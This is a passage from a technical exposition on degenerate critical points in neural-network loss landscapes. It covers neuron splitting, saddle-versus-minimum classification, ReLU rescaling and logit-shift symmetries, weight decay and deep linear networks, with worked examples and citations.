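Zhang and colleagues distinguish this degeneracy from the kind that Cooper's theorem describes, which depends on having more parameters than data. They argue that degenerate critical points are common whether or not a network is over-parameterised, as long as narrower networks have critical points. The 2022 paper attributes the difference to redundant neurons.

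On the sense of over-parameterisation that compares parameters with data, they are right. The two-copy tanh network shows this if its labels are always tanh x, so that it fits them exactly, and only the number of distinct positive inputs changes:

| Samples | Bound from counting, p − kn | Zero eigenvalues that the split adds | Corank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
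| 300 | −296 | 2 | 2 |

With one sample, the single-neuron network already has one zero eigenvalue, because it has two parameters and one label. The split adds two more. With two or more samples, the split accounts for the entire corank, and adding data does not change it. The mechanisms overlap: with one or two samples, counting parameters and labels is enough to account for every zero eigenvalue, so adding the two bounds would be wrong.

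Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with 10 neurons and 30 parameters, on 1,681 points generated by a four-neuron network. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Every neuron in the trained networks was either a copy of one of the four original neurons or part of a group whose output weights cancelled. At an exact fit of this form, the corank is at least 9, and at least 18 if all ten neurons are copies. Subtracting the number of data points from the number of parameters gives a lower bound of −1,651, which is uninformative because the corank cannot be negative.

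This can still be called over-parameterisation, because every embedded point has redundant neurons by construction. Fukumizu and colleagues use the word for a network with more neurons than it needs to realise a given function. On that definition, splitting shows how one kind of over-parameterisation produces zero eigenvalues, and is not a separate cause of degeneracy. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* similarly attributes connected sets of minimisers in highly over-parameterised networks to parameter redundancies and functional equivalences.

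Şimşek and colleagues use another definition, under which a network is over-parameterised if it is wider than the smallest network that fits the data exactly. If an exact fit requires four neurons, a three-neuron network is under-parameterised, but it still inherits degenerate critical points from networks with one or two neurons. A network can therefore have redundant neurons at some points even if it is too small to fit the data. Redundancy does not guarantee degeneracy, as the tanh network with corank 0 at the origin shows. For redundancy to cause degeneracy, the redundant neurons must arise in a way that preserves criticality and leaves some parameters free to vary.

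Very wide networks also inherit critical points from narrower ones. In *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) used Fukumizu and Amari's construction to find degenerate local minima with non-zero loss in deep networks that have a hidden layer with at least as many neurons as samples. They consider it unlikely that a well-initialised network would get stuck at one.

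The embedding principle guarantees that inherited critical points exist, but not that training ends at one. How much of the degeneracy in trained networks comes from redundant neurons is therefore an empirical question. With cross-entropy loss, the narrower network may have no critical point at finite weights for the wider one to inherit. Zhang and colleagues expect narrow networks to supply approximate critical points in that case, but leave open how to define them.

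## Which inherited points are minima and which are saddles

Splitting a neuron at a critical point usually gives a line of critical points in the wider network, some of which can be local minima and others saddles. Which type a point is depends on how the loss changes when the two copies' input weights move apart. The zero eigenvalue along the line does not distinguish minima from saddles, because every point on the line has it.

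### One neuron split in two

Take a network with one input and one output, and use the loss L = ½Σrᵢ², where rᵢ is the error on sample i. One neuron contributes aσ(wx) to the output, with a ≠ 0. Give its two copies output weights αa and (1 − α)a, where α is neither 0 nor 1, and move their input weights to w + u/α and w − u/(1 − α). To second order in u, the output changes by

Δf(x) = u² · aσ″(wx)x² / (2α(1 − α))

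The first-order terms are aσ′(wx)ux and its negative, so they cancel. The loss changes by ΣrᵢΔf(xᵢ) + ½ΣΔf(xᵢ)². Since Δf is of order u², the second sum is of order u⁴, which leaves

ΔL = u²h / (2α(1 − α)), where h = a Σ rᵢσ″(wxᵢ)xᵢ²

The number h depends only on the narrow network. The factor α(1 − α) is positive when α lies between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range, so the sign of ΔL switches at the two ends. If the narrow network is at a local minimum whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, this settles the type of every point on the line:

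| Share α | h positive | h negative |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | local minimum | strict saddle |
| below 0 or above 1 | strict saddle | local minimum |
| exactly 0 or 1 | non-strict saddle | non-strict saddle |

The last row needs a separate calculation. At α = 1 the second copy has output weight zero. If we give it a small output weight b, reduce the first copy's to a − b, and move the second copy's input weight by v, the loss changes by bv²h/(2a) plus smaller terms, so one sign of b lowers it. This decrease is third order, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

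The three-sample tanh network from the previous section, with w = a = 1 and labels of about 0.818, 0.766 and 1.144, has h ≈ −0.046. With an even split, moving the copies apart lowers the loss by about 0.091u², which accounts for the negative eigenvalue found there. With output weights 2 and −1, moving them apart raises the loss by about 0.011u², and the point is a local minimum. Reversing the signs of the errors changes the labels to about 0.705, 1.162 and 0.846 and gives h ≈ +0.046. The even split is then a local minimum, and the split into 2 and −1 is a saddle.

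At an exact fit all the errors are zero, so h = 0 and this test is inconclusive. It isn't needed there, because every point on the line is a global minimum.

### The inner Hessian

With d inputs, the number h becomes a d by d matrix:

B = a Σ rᵢσ″(w·xᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ

Fukumizu and Amari already used this matrix, B. In Petzka and Sminchisescu's restatement of Fukumizu and Amari's theorem, splitting a neuron at an isolated local minimum gives a local minimum if B is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) and 0 < α < 1, or if B is negative definite and α lies outside that range. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call B the inner Hessian. It is the block of the residual term for the neuron's own input weights.

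Their classification allows any number of copies and does not require the narrow minimum to be isolated. Let the copies have shares λ₁, λ₂, … of the output weight, adding up to 1, and move their input weights by vectors u₁, u₂, … with Σλⱼuⱼ = 0. The first-order effects on the output cancel again, and

ΔL = ½ Σ λⱼ uⱼᵀBuⱼ

to second order. For a smooth activation, one output and a local minimum with non-zero loss, Ding and colleagues prove the following:

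| Condition on the neuron | Critical points produced by splitting it |
|---|---|
| B positive definite | minima if all shares are positive, otherwise saddles |
| B negative definite | minima if one share is positive and all others are negative, otherwise saddles |
| B has eigenvalues of both signs | saddles only |
| B non-zero, with some zero eigenvalues and the rest of one sign | saddles wherever the shares fit neither pattern above |
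| Small changes to the input weights leave its training outputs unchanged | minima only |

They call the whole set of critical points a stationary plateau. The first two rows give mixed plateaus, the third gives an all-saddle plateau, and the last gives an all-minimum plateau. The fourth row leaves some points undecided.

Some splits are saddles for any non-zero B, such as one with shares of 1, 1 and −1. Moving the first two copies by u and −u changes the loss by uᵀBu, while moving the three copies by u, u and 2u changes it by −uᵀBu. Unless uᵀBu is zero, one of these moves lowers the loss. Ding and colleagues stress that such guaranteed saddles fill a region of positive volume in the space of shares. That is true for three or more copies, but with two copies these saddles occur only at α = 0 and α = 1.

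If B is zero, the outcome depends on higher derivatives. Ding and colleagues call a neuron locally effective if arbitrarily small changes to its input weights can make Σrᵢσ(w·xᵢ) non-zero. Splitting such a neuron always produces at least one saddle, because when one copy has a share of zero, changing its input weights can make its output correlate with the errors. A small output weight of the right sign then lowers the loss.

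Their theorems do not cover neurons that are neither locally effective nor constant on the training set. An example is a single tanh neuron without a bias, trained on x = 1 and x = −1 with label 1 for both. Its output is an odd function, so the loss is f(1)² + 1, and the point w = 0, a = 1 is a global minimum. The two errors cancel for every input weight, so the neuron is not locally effective, although its output varies with w. Every split of it still outputs zero and is a global minimum. Plateaus made up entirely of minima can therefore occur in this case too.

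Splitting a neuron at a saddle of the narrow network gives only saddles of the wide network. The narrow network has points of lower loss arbitrarily close to its saddle. Changing all the copies' input weights together, and their output weights in proportion to their shares, reproduces each of those points in the wide network with the same loss, so the split point is not a local minimum. It is not a local maximum either, because the squared loss curves upwards in the output weights, and Ding and colleagues show that a local maximum exists only where the loss is locally constant.

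### More outputs, more saddles

Minima survive splitting less often when the neuron feeds several outputs. Let aₛ be its weight to output s and define

Dₛ = Σᵢ rᵢₛσ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ

where rᵢₛ is the error of output s on sample i. At a critical point Σₛ aₛDₛ = 0. With one output and a non-zero output weight, D must therefore be zero. With two outputs, D₁ and D₂ can both be non-zero and cancel in the weighted sum.

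Now move an amount t of the weight to output s from one copy to the other, and at the same time move the input weights apart by u/α and −u/(1 − α). The loss changes by

ΔL = [t(u·Dₛ) + ½uᵀBu] / (α(1 − α))

to second order. There is no t² term, because moving output weight between identical copies does not affect the output. If u·Dₛ is not zero, making t large compared with u and choosing its sign correctly gives a negative value, whatever B is. The split point is then a strict saddle.

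Fukumizu and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer and at least two outputs, splitting a minimum with non-zero shares gives a saddle if B has eigenvalues of both signs, or if B is definite and some Dₛ is non-zero. In a deep network, the neurons of the next layer take the place of the outputs. Petzka and Sminchisescu show that a definite B with a suitable α gives minima there only if every Dₛ is zero. Every Dₛ is automatically zero in the last hidden layer of a network with one output. In earlier layers this condition is a strong extra requirement, and Petzka and Sminchisescu expect splits there to produce saddles more often than minima.

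### Dead ReLU neurons

For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the inner Hessian doesn't show whether an inherited point is a minimum or a saddle. Minima are instead preserved by dead neurons. A ReLU neuron is usually called dead if its preactivation is negative on every training sample. It then outputs zero on all of them, and still does after any small change to its parameters.

Fukumizu and colleagues prove that adding dead neurons to a local minimum of a ReLU network always gives another local minimum. They call such minima semi-flat, meaning that the loss is constant on a flat set of lower dimension than the parameter space but need not be constant in the remaining directions. All d + 1 + k parameters of a dead neuron are free to vary, and each adds a zero eigenvalue, even when the loss is not zero.

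*Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) extends the result to any activation that is constant on some interval. Every local minimum of a network with such an activation reappears, with the same output function, as a local minimum of every larger architecture.

### Minima and saddles at the kinks

Training a ReLU network can also stall exactly at a kink in the loss, where the gradient is undefined. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, classify these points for networks with one hidden layer, squared loss and an activation made of two straight pieces. The loss has a kink in a neuron's input weights w only where w is perpendicular to some training input. On each side of the kink the loss is a polynomial, so they calculate a separate slope for each direction.

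A point is stationary here if no direction has a negative slope. By this definition, |x| is stationary at zero and −|x| is not, which matches the behaviour of gradient descent. Under the more common Clarke definition, both are stationary.

Whether a stationary point is a minimum then depends on what Wu and colleagues call escape neurons. In a network with one output, an escape neuron has zero output weight, and turning its input weights slightly in some perpendicular direction would make its output correlate with the errors to first order. Giving the turned neuron a small output weight of the right sign then lowers the loss. Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. A stationary point with an escape neuron is never a minimum if the network has one output, but it can be if there are several, though they argue that such minima are rare.

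In the one-output case, every stationary point that is not a minimum has a direction along which the loss falls at second order. These networks therefore have no saddles like the tanh ones at α = 0 and α = 1, where the loss falls only at third order.

At a kink, splitting a neuron can make a stationary point non-stationary. Suppose that turning the original neuron's input weights in some direction raises the loss at a positive rate. If a copy gets a negative share of the output weight, turning its input weights the same way lowers the loss, so the split point is not stationary. Wu and colleagues prove that splitting preserves stationarity exactly when all these slopes are zero or no share is negative. Splitting a minimum without escape neurons gives another such minimum exactly when all the slopes are zero or every share is positive.

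This seems to contradict Fukumizu and colleagues, who found that splitting a ReLU neuron gives only saddles under mild conditions. Wu and colleagues reply that that theorem's assumptions do not hold in their setting. Unlimited data can also change the answer. Wu and colleagues cite work by Safran and colleagues on the expected loss, where several neurons with the same direction are enough to make a strict saddle. The ReLU's kinks give the expected loss curvature that the loss on a fixed training set lacks.

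### Slow training near inherited points

Strict saddles can delay training for a long time when their negative eigenvalues are small. At the evenly split tanh neuron, the largest eigenvalue is about 5.05 and the negative one about −0.023. (Both are three times the values in the previous section, which averaged the loss over the three samples.) Under gradient descent with small steps, an offset along the escape direction takes about 220 times as long to grow a thousandfold as an offset in the steepest direction takes to shrink a thousandfold. This delay comes from the small negative eigenvalue, not from the zero eigenvalue, whose direction follows the line of critical points and does not lower the loss.

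Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, observed such delays in a network with two tanh neurons and no biases. The target was 2 tanh(x), which one neuron can compute. They drew 100 inputs from a normal distribution, made one data set without noise and one with label noise of standard deviation 0.2, and ran gradient descent for two million steps. The network had four parameters, far fewer than the 100 labels.

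The early stages of training were nearly identical with and without noise. Training first stalled near the set of points inherited from smaller networks, then moved slowly through the region where the network computes nearly the right function. The training error then fell again in the noiseless case, but with noise it stayed almost flat near the optimum before the weights moved on to a solution that fitted some of the noise.

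Maleknia and Sato also prove that, with noise, the parameter settings that compute the true function are almost surely not critical points of the training loss. The second slowdown therefore happened near points that are not critical, so a flat stretch in a loss curve is not enough by itself to locate a critical point. They report two positive Hessian eigenvalues along the first plateau and typically one near the optimum, which they interpret as reduced instability. The count does not support this, because positive eigenvalues correspond to stable directions of gradient descent, and comparing stability would require the negative eigenvalues.

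Wu and colleagues trained a wider network, with 50 ReLU neurons, on five samples. They drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and ran 500,000 steps. The loss curve had three plateaus. The first two ended at about 42,000 and 152,000 steps, when groups of tiny neurons that were not dead began to grow. No such neurons remained on the third plateau, which Wu and colleagues identified as a local minimum. To check this, they added small random changes to the final weights, and the loss never fell.

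In a one-output ReLU network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps ‖w‖² − a² nearly constant for each neuron. A neuron that starts near zero therefore has input and output weights of nearly equal size throughout training. Wu and colleagues use this to prove that, in the limit of vanishing initial weights, training can approach only saddles where some neuron's weights are all zero. Training leaves these saddles when small neurons grow, whereas in the tanh example above it escapes when two copies separate. Both experiments suggest that inherited points slow training, but they used tiny networks, and the second also relied on extremely small initial weights.

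### Does widening remove bad minima?

Zhang and colleagues (2022) give one of the more general arguments that widening a network helps. They call a critical point "truly-bad" if it is not a strict saddle and no critical embedding ever turns it into one, and they prove that the whole residual term of the Hessian must be zero at such a point. In the proof, they make three copies of every hidden layer and give them output weights W, W and −W, which applies the shares 1, 1 and −1 to the entire network. Exact fits meet the condition automatically, but a local minimum with non-zero loss usually does not.

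So most bad minima of a narrow network have at least one strict saddle among their images in a wider network, but the other images can still be minima. In the tanh example, the split into output weights 2 and −1 is a local minimum with three positive eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue along the line. Gradient descent with small steps from any point close enough to it ends on the line, at the same non-zero loss. These starting points fill a region of positive volume, so adding the second neuron has not removed the bad minimum. The two-neuron network does have points with lower loss, because the even split has the same loss and a direction of descent.

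Even very wide networks can have local minima with non-zero loss. Petzka and Sminchisescu start from a one-neuron network with positive h and repeatedly split the same neuron, with α between 0 and 1. Each split multiplies h by a positive number, so the point remains a local minimum with non-zero loss at every width. This disproved a conjecture by Nguyen and Hein that all local minima of certain very wide networks are global.

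Width can provide a path out of a local minimum along which the loss never rises. In this construction, one can change α at constant loss until it leaves the interval from 0 to 1, and then descend. Petzka and Sminchisescu call a connected set of minima with such an exit a non-attracting region. They prove that every suboptimal local minimum belongs to one if some hidden layer has more neurons than there are samples and no later layer is wider than the one before it. The theorem applies to networks with one output, squared loss and a class of smooth activations that includes tanh. The gradient is zero all along the constant-loss line, so plain gradient descent that reaches a minimum there stays there. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a few samples, and the resulting noise may eventually move the weights out of the region.

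For ReLU networks, extra width can make training less likely to reach a global minimum. Jentzen and Riekert study networks with one hidden layer under the expected squared loss, with a target function that no such network can represent exactly. As the width grows, the probability that stochastic gradient descent or Adam stays above the lowest possible loss for that width tends to one. This happens because random initial weights in a wide enough layer almost certainly include some dead neurons, which receive no gradient and stay dead, whereas a network close enough to the lowest loss for its width must use every neuron. The remaining gap in loss may be tiny, as the theorem does not rule out training ending at local minima whose loss approaches the optimum as the width increases.

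## Degeneracy from continuous symmetries of the parameters

A ReLU network with plenty of data and no redundant neurons still has a degenerate Hessian at its critical points, because some continuous changes to its weights, called continuous symmetries, leave its output the same. These symmetries produce exact zero eigenvalues at saddles as well as minima, although usually not many.

### Why symmetry directions lie in the kernel

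A continuous symmetry is a smooth family of maps φₜ of the parameter space, one for each number t, with φ₀(θ) = θ and

L(φₜ(θ)) = L(θ) for every θ and t

Its generator g(θ) is the velocity of φₜ(θ) at t = 0, the direction in which the symmetry starts to move θ. Differentiating the equation above with respect to t at t = 0 gives g(θ)·∇L(θ) = 0. This holds at every θ, so we can differentiate it again, this time with respect to θ. The product rule gives

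Hg + (Dg)ᵀ∇L = 0

where Dg is the p by p matrix of first derivatives of g. At a critical point ∇L = 0, which leaves Hg = 0. Nothing in this proof depends on the size of the network, the number of samples or the value of the loss. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, credit the identity to earlier work by Kunin and colleagues. If several symmetries have linearly independent generators at a critical point, H has at least that many zero eigenvalues there, as Yang and Ziyin (2025) point out in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*.

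Constant loss along a single curve would give only gᵀHg = 0. A symmetry gives the stronger condition Hg = 0 because it also preserves the loss at all points around the curve.

The proof applies only at critical points, and it gives a nonzero kernel vector only where g is not zero. Kühn and Rosenow illustrate the first condition with the function (x² + y² − 1)², which is invariant under rotations about the origin. The generator at (x, y) is (−y, x). At the minimum (1, 0), the Hessian has eigenvalues 8 and 0, and the generator (0, 1) spans the kernel. At (1.1, 0), which is not a critical point, the curvature in the same direction is 0.84. The origin is a critical point, but rotation leaves it in place, so the generator there is zero. Both eigenvalues of the Hessian at the origin are −4.

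Similarly, in the one-neuron network with output awx, multiplying w by a nonzero number and dividing a by it preserves the output, but leaves the weights unchanged when both are zero. This symmetry is therefore compatible with the corank of 0 at the origin when the label is 1.

### Permutations and sign flips

Reordering neurons and flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's weights and bias also preserve the output. These symmetries are discrete, so they cannot be applied in arbitrarily small steps. They therefore have no generator and produce no zero eigenvalues. For example, x² + y² is unchanged by swapping x and y or flipping either sign, and its Hessian at the origin has corank 0. In a network of 10 tanh neurons, none of them redundant, the discrete symmetries turn one minimum into 10! × 2¹⁰ (about 3.7 billion) separate copies.

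A discrete symmetry constrains the Hessian H at any point it leaves fixed. Yang and Ziyin show that if the symmetry is a matrix P that swaps or flips parameters, and Pθ = θ, then PᵀHP = H, so H does not mix the directions that P preserves with those it reverses. A neuron split evenly into two copies is an example, since swapping the copies leaves the parameters unchanged. The zero eigenvalue there comes from the freedom to shift output weight between the copies, not from the swap. This freedom exists only where the copies' input weights agree, so it is not a symmetry of the whole parameter space.

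### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

ReLU rescaling multiplies a neuron's input weights w and bias b by a positive number c and divides its output weights a by c. It preserves the output because σ(cz) = cσ(z). Setting c = eᵗ gives the generator

g = (w, b, −a)

with zeros for all the other parameters. In a network with one hidden layer, the generators of different neurons involve different parameters, so they are independent. The Hessian thus has at least m zero eigenvalues at every critical point where it exists, unless all the parameters of some neuron are zero. For networks with two hidden layers of h neurons each, Arjevani counts 2h independent rescalings at generic parameter settings.

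Away from critical points, the identity above gives gᵀHg = −2a·∂L/∂a. If training stops early, the remaining gradient can therefore make these zero eigenvalues slightly positive or negative.

The gradient is perpendicular to g, so training with very small steps nearly conserves ‖w‖² + b² − ‖a‖² for each neuron. The initial weights then largely determine which rescaled version of a solution training can reach. These versions form a curve that runs to infinity, so the method in Liu's *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (2026) does not apply to them. That method uses symmetry to prove that a bounded region contains critical points without finding them. It requires a compact symmetry group, such as the rotations, and a gradient that is nowhere zero on the region's boundary. The ReLU rescaling group is not compact, and a curve of critical points that runs to infinity must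 cross the boundary of any bounded region it enters, so the gradient is zero where it crosses.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

A classifier trained with cross-entropy converts its k outputs z₁, …, zₖ, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

qⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Adding a number s to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(s), so the probabilities and the loss stay the same.

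The output layer can produce such shifts in m + 1 independent ways. Adding t to all k output weights of one neuron in the last hidden layer changes every logit on a given sample by t times that neuron's output. This change is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the loss. Adding t to all k output biases also shifts every logit equally.

Each of these symmetries moves θ to θ + tv, where v is the same vector wherever θ is. The generator is constant, so Dg = 0 and the identity reduces to

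Hv = 0 at every θ

H has these m + 1 zero eigenvalues wherever it exists, not only at critical points. This is useful for cross-entropy, which may have no critical points at finite weights. Arjevani proves the result for two outputs in a different way, but the argument here works for any number of outputs, any activation and any arrangement of earlier layers.

Fixing one logit at zero removes this freedom and leaves k − 1 outputs. Kühn and Rosenow observed the matching drop in a linear network with 20 inputs and 3 outputs, which had 60 non-zero eigenvalues with squared loss and 40 with softmax.

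### How many zero eigenvalues symmetry explains

In the 79,510-parameter image classifier, which has 100 hidden ReLU neurons, rescaling gives 100 zero eigenvalues at a critical point, and logit shifts give 101. If every hidden neuron has a non-zero input weight or bias, the two sets of directions are independent and together give 201 zero eigenvalues, or 0.25% of the spectrum. At non-critical points, only the 101 from logit shifts are certain.

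With m hidden neurons, symmetry makes 2m + 1 of the 795m + 10 eigenvalues zero, which is about 0.25% at any width. In deeper networks this share shrinks with width, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width, while the number of rescalings and logit shifts grows only linearly.

For ordinary ReLU classifiers, whose measured spectra often have well over 90% of their eigenvalues near zero, these counts do not support Yang and Ziyin's suggestion that continuous symmetries explain the large near-zero bulk in over-parameterised networks. Symmetries explain a larger share of the zero eigenvalues in very small networks. In Arjevani's example with 18 parameters and a corank of 12, four rescalings and three logit shifts account for 7 of the 12 zeros. But Arjevani notes that in the settings studied, symmetry directions generally make up a vanishing fraction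 of the kernel, and most of the rest are flat directions that no symmetry generates.

Attention layers have more continuous symmetries. An attention head multiplies token vectors x and x′ by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, each with r rows, and scores the pair by the inner product (Qx)·(Kx′). The scores depend only on QᵀK, so replacing Q by PQ and K by (Pᵀ)⁻¹K leaves them unchanged for any invertible r by r matrix P. Yang and Ziyin mention this symmetry, which deep linear networks share. If Q has rank r, the symmetry gives the Hessian r² zero eigenvalues at a critical point. With r = 64 and token vectors of length 768, r² is 4,096, about 4% of the 98,304 parameters in Q and K. Many language models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. P must then commute with these rotations, which typically reduces the number of zero eigenvalues from this symmetry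 to 64.

### Symmetries that hold only approximately

Kühn and Rosenow propose that most of the near-zero bulk comes from approximate symmetries. A network without activation functions has many more exact symmetries than a ReLU network, because any invertible change of basis between its layers preserves the output. To see what happens to the zero eigenvalues from these extra symmetries, they introduced the activation gradually, using a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0 gives a linear network, and ε = 1 gives ReLU.

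They did this for a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and no biases, at an exact fit to a target network with the same weights. For ε = 0, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero. Of these, the 20 that come from rescalings stay at zero as ε grows, and nearly all the others rise in proportion to ε². For ReLU, 63 large eigenvalues lie above a small gap and 397 below it. Only 20 of those 397 are exactly zero, although a histogram might suggest a corank of nearly 400.

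Kühn and Rosenow also trained a ReLU network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10. Rescalings and logit shifts would give it 384 zero eigenvalues at a critical point, less than 0.1% of the total. In the linear version of the network, 93% of parameter directions are symmetries. They rescaled the images to limit the effect of low-variance input directions, giving 100 input directions equal variance and the rest much less. They then measured how much of each Hessian eigenvector lay in the space spanned by the linear network's symmetries and the low-variance directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 most curved eigenvectors lay almost entirely outside this space, and the less curved ones almost entirely inside it.

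The result for the most curved eigenvectors is more informative, since even a random vector would have 99.8% of its squared length inside so large a space. On images with their original variances, the transition was less sharp. In a convolutional network with 201 parameters, the 11 least curved eigenvectors lay almost entirely in an 11-dimensional space of approximate symmetries, where a random vector would have only 5.5% of its squared length. This is good evidence that broken symmetries leave directions of low curvature. These directions explain why many eigenvalues are small, but they don't add to the corank.

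### Curvature after removing the symmetries

Rescaling changes the non-zero eigenvalues of H. When the one-neuron network fits the label 1, its non-zero eigenvalue is a² + w². It equals 2 at a = w = 1 and about 100 at a = 0.1 and w = 10, although the network computes the same function at both points. To avoid this dependence on scale, one can treat all parameter settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measure curvature on the resulting quotient space.

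For the one-neuron network with positive weights, the product u = aw is a coordinate on the quotient space. As a function of u, the loss is ½(u − 1)². Its second derivative is 1, so the minimum at u = 1 is nondegenerate, although the loss has degenerate minima as a function of a and w.

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, extend this to networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, for ReLU and similar activations. Such a network has m(d + 1) parameters, and removing one rescaling per neuron leaves a quotient space of dimension md. Dong and Cheng measure lengths in this space by how much the training outputs change, and define the effective Hessian as the Hessian of the loss on the quotient. At a critical point, the corank of the effective Hessian is the corank of H minus m. They prove that if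 all eigenvalues of the effective Hessian are positive there, the point is a local minimum, and nearby points with the same loss differ from it only by a symmetry.

The theory applies only at regular points, where rescalings are the only directions that leave all training outputs unchanged to first order. This excludes split neurons, neurons with zero output weight, and small data sets. Small data sets are excluded because J must have rank md, which requires at least md samples. For 100 neurons and 784 inputs, that is 78,400 samples, more than the MNIST training set contains. At a regular point that fits the data exactly under squared loss, the kernel of H equals the kernel of J, so the effective Hessian is non-degenerate. Symmetry can therefore be the sole cause of degeneracy at a minimum, but the regularity condition excludes most other causes by assumption.

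Those other causes are present in an experiment in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026). Miyagawa measures flatness by the sum of the eigenvalues of the quotient Hessian. At an exact fit, this sum is at most 2B/η if stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η is stable there, meaning that one step of the linearised dynamics does not increase the expected squared distance from the solution. Miyagawa trained 10 ReLU neurons with four inputs on 25 samples and tested 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate. All 11 stable combinations satisfied the bound.

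That network has 50 parameters, so its quotient space has 40 dimensions. With 25 samples, the quotient Hessian at an exact fit has rank at most 25, so at least 15 of its eigenvalues are zero even after the symmetry is removed. These zeros cannot be detected from the sum of the eigenvalues because they add nothing to it.

### What weight decay changes

Weight decay adds a penalty ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ is a small positive number. If H is still the Hessian of the original loss L, the penalised loss has Hessian H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. At its critical points ∇L = −λθ, so the gradient term in the identity no longer vanishes. For a symmetry with generator g = Sθ, where S is a fixed matrix, the identity becomes

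(H + λI)g = λ(S + Sᵀ)θ

A rotation has Sᵀ = −S, so the right-hand side is zero and the zero eigenvalue remains. This is because a rotation does not change the length of θ, and therefore leaves the penalty unchanged.

For ReLU rescaling, S is diagonal, with entries 1 for the neuron's input weights and bias and −1 for its output weights. The right-hand side is then 2λg, so g is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2λ. Among the rescaled versions of a neuron, the penalty is smallest where ‖w‖² + b² = ‖a‖² and rises in both directions from there. For the one-neuron network with label 1 and λ = 0.01, the minima are at a = w = ±√0.99, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02 = 2λ.

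Logit shifts satisfy Hv = 0 everywhere, so weight decay gives them the eigenvalue λ. At a critical point of its penalised loss, the 79,510-parameter classifier has 100 rescaling directions with eigenvalue 2λ and 101 logit-shift directions with eigenvalue λ. All 201 eigenvalues are now nonzero, but with λ = 10⁻⁴, in many measurements they would still fall in the near-zero bulk.

An attention head keeps some of its exact zero eigenvalues. In the example with r = 64, 2,016 of the 4,096 symmetry directions are rotations and keep the eigenvalue zero, while the other 2,080 get the eigenvalue 2λ. This assumes that Q still has full rank and that the model does not rotate queries and keys by position.

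### Are symmetries a form of over-parameterisation?

ReLU rescaling, like any other continuous symmetry that changes the parameters but preserves the outputs, makes a network over-parameterised in the sense that its parameterisation is redundant. This redundancy has little to do with size, since even a network with a single ReLU neuron and unlimited data has it.

The effect of logit shifts depends on whether the output is taken to be the logits or the probabilities, since the shifts change only the logits. For a tanh classifier without redundant neurons, the set of logit functions can therefore have as many dimensions as there are parameters, while the set of probability functions has m + 1 fewer.

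A symmetry can also come from the data. Arjevani shows that a symmetry of the data distribution can combine with one of the network to leave the expected loss unchanged. A simple example has one neuron, two inputs and the activation function z². With no bias and an output weight fixed at 1, the network's output is (w·x)² and its only parameters are the two entries of w. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the label is ‖x‖², the expected squared loss is

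L(w) = (3/2)‖w‖⁴ − 4‖w‖² + 4

The minima form the circle ‖w‖² = 4/3, and the Hessian at each of them has eigenvalues 16 and 0. Rotating w changes the function the network computes but not the expected loss, because rotating the inputs doesn't change the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

This minimum is degenerate even though the network is not over-parameterised in any of the four senses. The data are unlimited, so the network does not have more parameters than data. It has only one neuron, so it has no very wide layer, and that neuron is not redundant. The functions it can compute form a two-dimensional set, matching its two parameters. On a finite random sample, the rotational symmetry is only approximate, and the zero eigenvalue generally becomes small but non-zero.

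## Degeneracy from depth: vanishing layers and deep linear networks

A continuous symmetry gives no zero Hessian eigenvalue at a point that it fixes, but such a point can still be extremely degenerate in a network with two or more hidden layers. If three weight matrices are zero, changing any two of them still leaves a zero matrix between the input and the output, so the output does not change to second order.

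### Products of two and three numbers

The smallest examples are linear networks with one neuron per layer and no biases, trained on one sample with input 1 and label 1. With one hidden layer, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². As in earlier sections, its minima have corank 1, and the origin is a saddle with corank 0 because the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1.

A second hidden layer adds a third factor:

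L(u, v, w) = ½(uvw − 1)²

The gradient is (uvw − 1) times the vector (vw, uw, uv). It is zero when uvw = 1 or when at least two of the three weights are zero.

| Critical points | Eigenvalues of H | Corank | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| uvw = 1 | u²v² + u²w² + v²w², 0, 0 | 2 | global minimum |
| (u, 0, 0) with u ≠ 0, and likewise on the other axes | u, −u, 0 | 1 | strict saddle |
| the origin | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | non-strict saddle |

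Symmetry explains the corank in the first two rows. Rescaling pairs of weights gives the generators (u, −v, 0) and (0, v, −w), which are independent at every minimum. On the u-axis, only the first is non-zero. At the origin, both are zero, so symmetry explains none of the corank of 3 there.

Expanding the loss shows why:

L = ½ − uvw + ½(uvw)²

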